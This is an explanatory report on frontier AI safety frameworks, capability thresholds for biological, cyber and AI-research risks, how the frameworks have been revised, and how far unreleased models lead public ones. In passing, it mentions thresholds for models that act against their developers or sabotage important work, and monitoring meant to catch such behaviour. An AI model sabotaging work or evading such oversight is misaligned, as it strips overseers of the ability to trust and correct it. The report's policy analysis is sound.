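# Frontier AI capability thresholds and the gap between unreleased and public models

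## What are frontier models and capability thresholds?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable of its time, whether or not anyone outside the company that built it can use it. Most are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and computer code and can write, program, answer questions and, with suitable software, operate a computer. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as skill at helping someone make a biological weapon, at which the developer commits to strengthen its safeguards or reconsider whether to proceed. Developers publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, which also describe their tests and safeguards.

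The models that count as frontier models change as AI advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify today. Researchers have also defined the term differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserved it for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the paper's proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

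### From training to release

The first stage of training a model is pretraining. The model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which it uses to predict the next word fragment in a text. A training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve these predictions. The average prediction error is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. After pretraining, the model has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which involves setting the model tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long problems and refuse some requests.

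Developers can start internal testing for dangerous abilities during training, using saved intermediate versions of the model, but the main testing needs a version close to the final one. Automated tests take days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A closer examination of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the testers find something.

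Meanwhile, the developer's own staff may already be using the model to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment can continue whether or not outsiders ever get access. In many cases a restricted release follows, in which the developer gives access to selected outsiders, such as trusted business partners or "red-teamers" (specialists who try to make the model misbehave). In a general release, anyone can use the model through a chatbot or through an interface that lets other companies build on it. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended that developers widen access gradually as evidence of safety builds up. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may run a small release while its testers are still working.

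The public usually first learns of a model when the developer releases it, whether to a restricted group or generally. Before that, outsiders hear of it only if the company discloses it or an employee leaks it. California's SB 53 (2025) also ties public reporting to release. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it makes the model available for others to use. Sharing the model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not trigger this requirement. Large developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, but they send summaries of those assessments to a state office in confidence. The reporting duty is already in force, according to the National Law Review.

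Some governments have information about AI models that the public doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested over 30 models in the two years before it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies.

### Capability, misuse, uplift and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone competent tries to get the most out of it, which may be well beyond what it does when asked plainly. Trying to close that gap is called elicitation. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users of early language models discovered after release that telling a model to reason step by step made its answers markedly better, even though the model had not changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) therefore counted a model as having a dangerous ability if testers could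 bring it out with extra work costing less than 1% of the original training. The permitted methods included better prompts, access to tools, further training on narrow data, and "scaffolding", meaning software that lets a model work through many steps. Developers also keep special versions for testing that rarely refuse, because a refusal hides an ability and a determined user may find a way around it.

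The simplest capability thresholds concern misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Other thresholds concern models that act against their developer's intentions with no malicious user involved.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other tools that person has. In a hypothetical test where 10% of novices finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 25% finish it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on which tools are in the baseline. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks and excluded other companies' models. Including them would let each developer point to a rival's dangerous model and conclude that its own added no risk.

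Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. For example, a one in ten thousand chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people means an expected ten deaths a year. The field has no agreed cut-off for severity. Anthropic wrote in 2023 of catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

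### A threshold taken apart

If a developer fears its model could help a novice make a known pathogen, its threshold needs to specify the ability, how that ability could cause harm, and the required response.

The ability might be guiding a person with basic scientific training through the production of a known pathogen, with a success rate well above what that person would manage using textbooks and a search engine. The way to harm is that some people would like to carry out an attack with such a pathogen, but few of them have the laboratory skill, which is part of what stops them. If a model supplies that skill, more attempts succeed. The response is what the developer must do once the model has the ability. It might have to secure the weights against theft, add filters that detect and block such requests, and hold back the release until both work. The developer needs the argument about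 harm to justify singling out this ability from the thousands of others a model has, and needs the response so that crossing the threshold leads to action.

To find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, testers can start with an inexpensive check described by the Frontier Model Forum, which compares the model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testers can stop there. If it scores higher, biologists identify the steps at which novices normally fail, such as hands-on laboratory technique, and test whether the model can coach someone through them. The most direct test is a trial that compares how well novices using the model and a control group using only ordinary online resources perform a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such a trial can overstate the risk because it supplies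 a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find. It can also understate the risk because a small group of participants may be too few to reveal a real effect.

A developer could instead respond to misuse after it occurs. That works tolerably for harms that start small and grow, because the company can tighten access as reports come in. It fails for events no one can reverse, such as an epidemic or the copying of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several public websites within a week.

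Safeguards also take time to build, so a company that waits for a disaster before starting will be too late. Anthropic's 2023 policy acknowledged that meeting its higher safety levels might require research breakthroughs. It required security measures before the company trained a model at the next level, and protections against misuse before it deployed one. In remarks Anthropic published in 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

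Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do, but how much harm follows also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants. Other industries limit the risk itself. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably enough for such limits. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide what risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

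This is a sensible compromise, but companies choose the thresholds and usually run the tests. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main challenges, since a company may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, and so judge its model to be below its own threshold. Koessler and colleagues regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

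### Training compute as a stand-in

Lawmakers have mostly preferred to use training compute, which is easier to measure. It is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 pose "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26.

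Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. More compute has also tended to mean lower loss and greater ability, but the relationship is imprecise. Algorithms improve every year, so the same ability takes fewer operations, and a small model trained on biological data may be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on ordinary text. Work after pretraining also makes it harder to decide what to count. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that this work can add as much ability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But in 2024 the later training typically used only about 1% as many operations as pretraining, and they advised leaving it out. A year later, California's legislators included reinforcement learning in the total.

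Cohere, itself an AI developer, objected in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that more training compute does not necessarily bring more risk. This is a strong objection to any rule that would restrict models based on compute alone. It is weaker against Heim and Koessler's recommendation to use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look and capability tests to determine the safeguards. SB 53 works roughly this way. The law covers models based on the number of operations used to train them, and the largest developers must then define and assess their own capability thresholds.

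A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as more models exceed it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its records estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. Its central projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. By then, most models above the threshold would be far behind the frontier. To allow for this, California requires a state department to review the definition every year.

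### Where the idea came from

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, pointed out that a model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 175 billion got it right 80% of the time. The case for thresholds grew out of this observation, because harmful skills could appear in the same way, and a developer might finish training without knowing most of what its model could do.

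If dangerous abilities can't be predicted, models have to be tested for them. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for nine kinds, including cyberattack, deception and the acquisition of weapons. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its users' intentions. This works like a capability threshold because it judges a model by what it could do, before any harm occurs. In July, Anderljung and colleagues added that released models spread quickly and are hard to control, and concluded that self-regulation by the companies would probably not be enough.

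Self-regulation came first. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had suggested that developers tie each increase in capability to safeguards decided in advance. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It loosely based its levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in 2024.

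At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, from Amazon and Meta to China's Zhipu.ai, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, and most chose capability. In a separate statement, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported an emerging consensus among its members on the core thresholds for cyberattack.

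## Where do developers set their thresholds, and what follows when one is crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Of the three, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set them for cyberattacks. The companies differ more in what they must do once a model crosses a threshold, and in whether that duty begins during training, at internal deployment or only at release.

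Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

OpenAI uses two levels. High covers abilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical covers those that open "a qualitatively new threat vector". It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. In April 2026 the company added lower Tracked Capability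 Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. Anthropic defines each threshold separately, without a general scale.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier". With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could do what would otherwise require hiring one of a few hundred leading specialists.

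OpenAI similarly rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It rates a model Critical if the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or, when connected to laboratory equipment, produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. Google DeepMind has one Critical Capability Level for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adding "expected harm at severe scale".

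All three companies use baselines fixed in the past. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines leave out rivals' current models, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did. But a company can take rivals into account at the next stage, when it decides how strong its safeguards need to be.

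### Cyberattack

OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It rates a model Critical if the model can use tools to develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model reaches Google DeepMind's level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale.

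Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack. An earlier version of the policy listed cyber operations among the threats it covered, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies by the evaluation group METR. Anthropic can still discuss cyber risk in its reports, but no stated level of cyber ability now obliges it to act. This omission is serious because OpenAI's first Critical model, announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), received that rating for cyberattack.

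### AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability closer and leave less time to prepare. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. A sign of this could be "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (four weeks, for example), with that pace sustained for several months.

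Google DeepMind sets two thresholds for models that help develop AI. A model reaches the first if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the second if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two cases. In one, its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. In the other, the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

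Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would correspond to a gain of about 59,000-fold (9^5). A company whose progress tripled in speed could cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's measure of pace, although the two use different baselines.

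### Who decides, and what a crossing triggers

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin and criticised its reliance on internal judgement. None of the three frameworks gives a government or independent evaluator a veto.

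If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for a model's weights and requires an internal review of the remaining risk before release. If the model has reached a Critical Capability Level, the review must include a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable.

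For models that cross the lower biological threshold, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include filters on dangerous requests, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and measures against theft of the model's weights. For the threshold on new weapons, it promises to extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. If a model crosses the AI-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity inside the company and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It would also publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them.

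All three companies may take rivals into account when they judge the remaining risk. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the Trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Google DeepMind treats the existence of a similar public model with weaker safeguards as one reason to think its own release adds little risk, and it sets no such conditions on the comparison.

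### Training, internal use and release

An unreleased model can be in training or already at work inside the company. The frameworks treat those stages differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Critical: halt until safeguards are specified | Adequate security for the weights |
| Internal deployment | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater misalignment or AI-research risk | High in cyber: safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Review before high-risk use, for AI-research and misalignment levels only |
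| Release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | High: safeguards first | Review of remaining risk first |
| Forecast crossings | An expected doubling of AI progress counts | Models "forecasted to reach Critical" need extra safeguards | Alert thresholds warn that a model may cross before its next assessment |
| Repeat assessments | Risk Report every three to six months | With each covered deployment; no fixed interval | Before a new frontier model's first release, then after material changes |

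Google DeepMind's safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to stop its own staff from misusing a model. A model can reach the first of the company's AI-research levels only after the company has deployed it internally and used it to speed up development. Google DeepMind may use information about its own research progress, as well as tests, to judge how close a model is to that level.

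Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis after it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risk. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then, and the rule doesn't require Anthropic to get permission to proceed. It also doesn't cover biological risk from internal models. In practice, Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally, a process described in its August 2026 *Risk Report*.

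On paper, OpenAI has the widest coverage before release. Its framework applies to important AI agents that only its own staff use, and the company may test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. In August 2026, it had to apply these rules to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating. Before confirming whether Astra had crossed the threshold, it paused internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued other development. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

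The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argued that the trigger should come even earlier, with developers required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said a framework was in preparation.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, as the company described it in 2025. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it would pause development and deployment, as the research institute GovAI explained in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, separated the measures Anthropic plans to take itself from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.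 Anthropic wrote of the industry measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards and the others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found that fixed lists of safeguards for future abilities were too rigid.

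Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

The main counterargument predates the change. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warned that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could all weaken their standards together. If every company's restraint depends on the others', none may ever have to stop. A promise to pause also matters most when pausing is hard, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise for cases where a careless rival would gain ground.

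Anthropic still commits to delaying models above its AI-research threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, had contained the risk. That delay would last until its own protections were at least as good. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor.

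Both commitments also depend on Anthropic knowing about other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Secrecy about unreleased models therefore weakens the commitments, as well as making them hard for outsiders to check.

Anthropic can still hold back voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding rule. But the pause covered only general release, and the company can end it when it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable",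 while proposing legislation that would include speed limits.

### How outside reviewers grade the frameworks

In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a vague clause could count as much as a precise one. It made the comparison before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

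In a review for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the same number of companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Under these criteria, a good framework states how much risk the company will accept, in terms of probability and severity. It then pairs each measurable warning sign with a measurable standard of protection that the company must meet when the sign appears.

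Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking measures that at least one competitor already has. The best existing practices would earn 75% in governance, where the median was 20%, the widest gap in any area. In risk analysis they would earn only 39%, which suggests that the methods are immature.

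Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected to OpenAI's approach, which tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that someone can measure it. This makes thresholds clearer, but an unfamiliar danger may go untracked until someone works out how to measure it.

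The percentages depend on the grading criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field with little experience. They also graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has committed to. Their more useful finding is that vague commitments, with phrases such as "as appropriate", make it hard to predict a company's decisions or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

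### Can a company move a threshold as it gets close?

Each company writes its own thresholds and can rewrite them, so it may loosen a threshold just before complying with it becomes burdensome. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, with a log of the changes, which makes its revisions the easiest to check.

Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. Other changes loosened requirements that Anthropic had recently failed to meet. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin its policy mentioned. The revised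 policy lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic said that the short deadline had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably, which may well be right.

Another revision, in May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated the standard later that month. It argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that theft by a few employees therefore mattered less.

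The AI-research threshold fits the objection best. Under the 2025 policy, a model reached the first level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy, and the current table omits the entry-level threshold. The remaining AI-research threshold is much higher and requires a model to be able to replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of progress. Anthropic kept some of the earlier level's purpose in a separate threshold for models that could sabotage important work, and it reports on that risk regularly.

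Anthropic reworded the new threshold in April and again in July. The July revision specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count as a crossing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. Anthropic says this idea has been hard to put into measurable terms. Each step has a plausible justification, but because the company can't yet define the threshold precisely, it has a great deal of freedom to decide that the threshold hasn't been crossed.

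In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In the same revision, it made AI self-improvement a separate category. When Astra approached the Critical level for cyberattack, OpenAI did not change the threshold. It quoted the 2025 wording in August 2026 and concluded in September that the model had met the threshold.

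OpenAI was still working out what its Critical threshold required when it already had a model that might have crossed it. The 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, after OpenAI had said it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra.

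Google DeepMind's latest revision mostly did the opposite by adding the lower, tracked levels. But its framework lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if further analysis shows that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

Outside checks on such changes are weak. Anthropic's board must approve revisions in consultation with the Trust, but the company may publish them on the day they take effect. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by loosening a commitment in advance.

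## How far are developers' unreleased models ahead of public ones?

The release gap is the difference in capability between a developer's strongest model and the strongest one the public can use. In the cases with usable dates or scores, it has ranged from about three weeks of progress to more than half a year. Outsiders can measure it in calendar time, in points on a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks), or by the tasks that only an unreleased model has completed. Developers rarely disclose enough for them to use all three measures on the same model.

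### Calendar time

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. In between, it launched ChatGPT with a model considerably weaker than GPT-4.

The wait for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, was shorter, at 117 days. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models.

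In July 2025, OpenAI reported that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The company launched GPT-5 a few weeks later but did not release the olympiad model. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), the public would not get it for months. A developer may therefore have an unreleased model that is better at some things than the product it has just launched.

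The length of the gap in calendar time depends on the starting date. A developer may finish training a model well before announcing it, and seldom publishes the date training ended. The model also changes before release. OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 until its release, so the public version differed somewhat from the one that existed in August 2022. AI also improves faster in some years than in others, so seven months in 2022 is hard to compare with seven months in 2026.

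### Points on a capability index

Dividing a gap in index points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year converts the gap into time. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1, released three days before the company announced o3, scores 142.67, and o3 scores 147.06. The difference of 4.4 points comes to 0.31 years, or about 115 days, which is almost exactly how long the public waited for o3. However, o1 and o3 are among the models that define the trend, which makes the match less impressive. The o3 score is also for the version OpenAI released in April, which may differ from the one it announced in December.

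Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) plots the company's public models on this index alongside several unreleased ones. On the web forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, that difference equals 20 to 21 days of progress, which matches dprkay's estimate of three weeks.

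Such a small gap may not be real. As dprkay points out, the chart's error bars are very large, and the post doesn't settle which model in each pair scores higher. The post's guess, based on the matching dates, is that each pair is two saved versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison tells us little about how far ahead the next generation is.

Converting a gap in points into time also depends on the rate of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. At the earlier pace, a 1.6-point gap would have represented about six weeks of progress.

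Other gaps are much larger. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in April 2026, scored roughly eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model at the time. That gap equals a little over three months of progress at 29 points a year, or more than six months at the earlier pace. Recent unreleased models also seem to score above the trend in public models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding them to the data raises the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

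### Tasks that only unreleased models have done

An index can miss an ability that none of its benchmarks covers. The most striking evidence of the release gap in 2026 came from unsolved mathematics problems, and no benchmark score could have shown it.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, called this significant progress on a related problem. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

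On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that he too had used an unreleased research version of Claude. Neither announcement included an index score for the model, so nobody outside Anthropic can convert these results into a lead in points or months.

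In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

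These results don't prove that public models would have failed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, roughly estimated that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do, and so can do far more even with the same model. Alpöge is also an expert who could steer Claude's work. Some of the apparent gap between models may therefore come from differences in money and expertise. A fair test would give a public model the same mathematician, number of attempts and computing budget.

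Tasks are still the measure closest to how developers word their capability thresholds. A lead of a few index points might put an unreleased model over a threshold that the public model falls just short of. But a large lead in mathematics doesn't necessarily mean an equal lead in biology or cyberattacks.

### Why developers hold models back

Testing accounts for part of the delay, but checks for dangerous abilities usually take days or weeks, far less than GPT-4's seven-month delay. According to AI Frontiers, the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep their models in-house for months before release to refine as well as test them.

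Some unreleased models are unfinished. Partway through reinforcement learning, a model may solve very hard problems but handle ordinary requests clumsily. The olympiad model was an experiment, and the Claude models that worked on the Riemann hypothesis were research versions. A developer may never turn such a model into a product, and may instead apply lessons from it to a later model.

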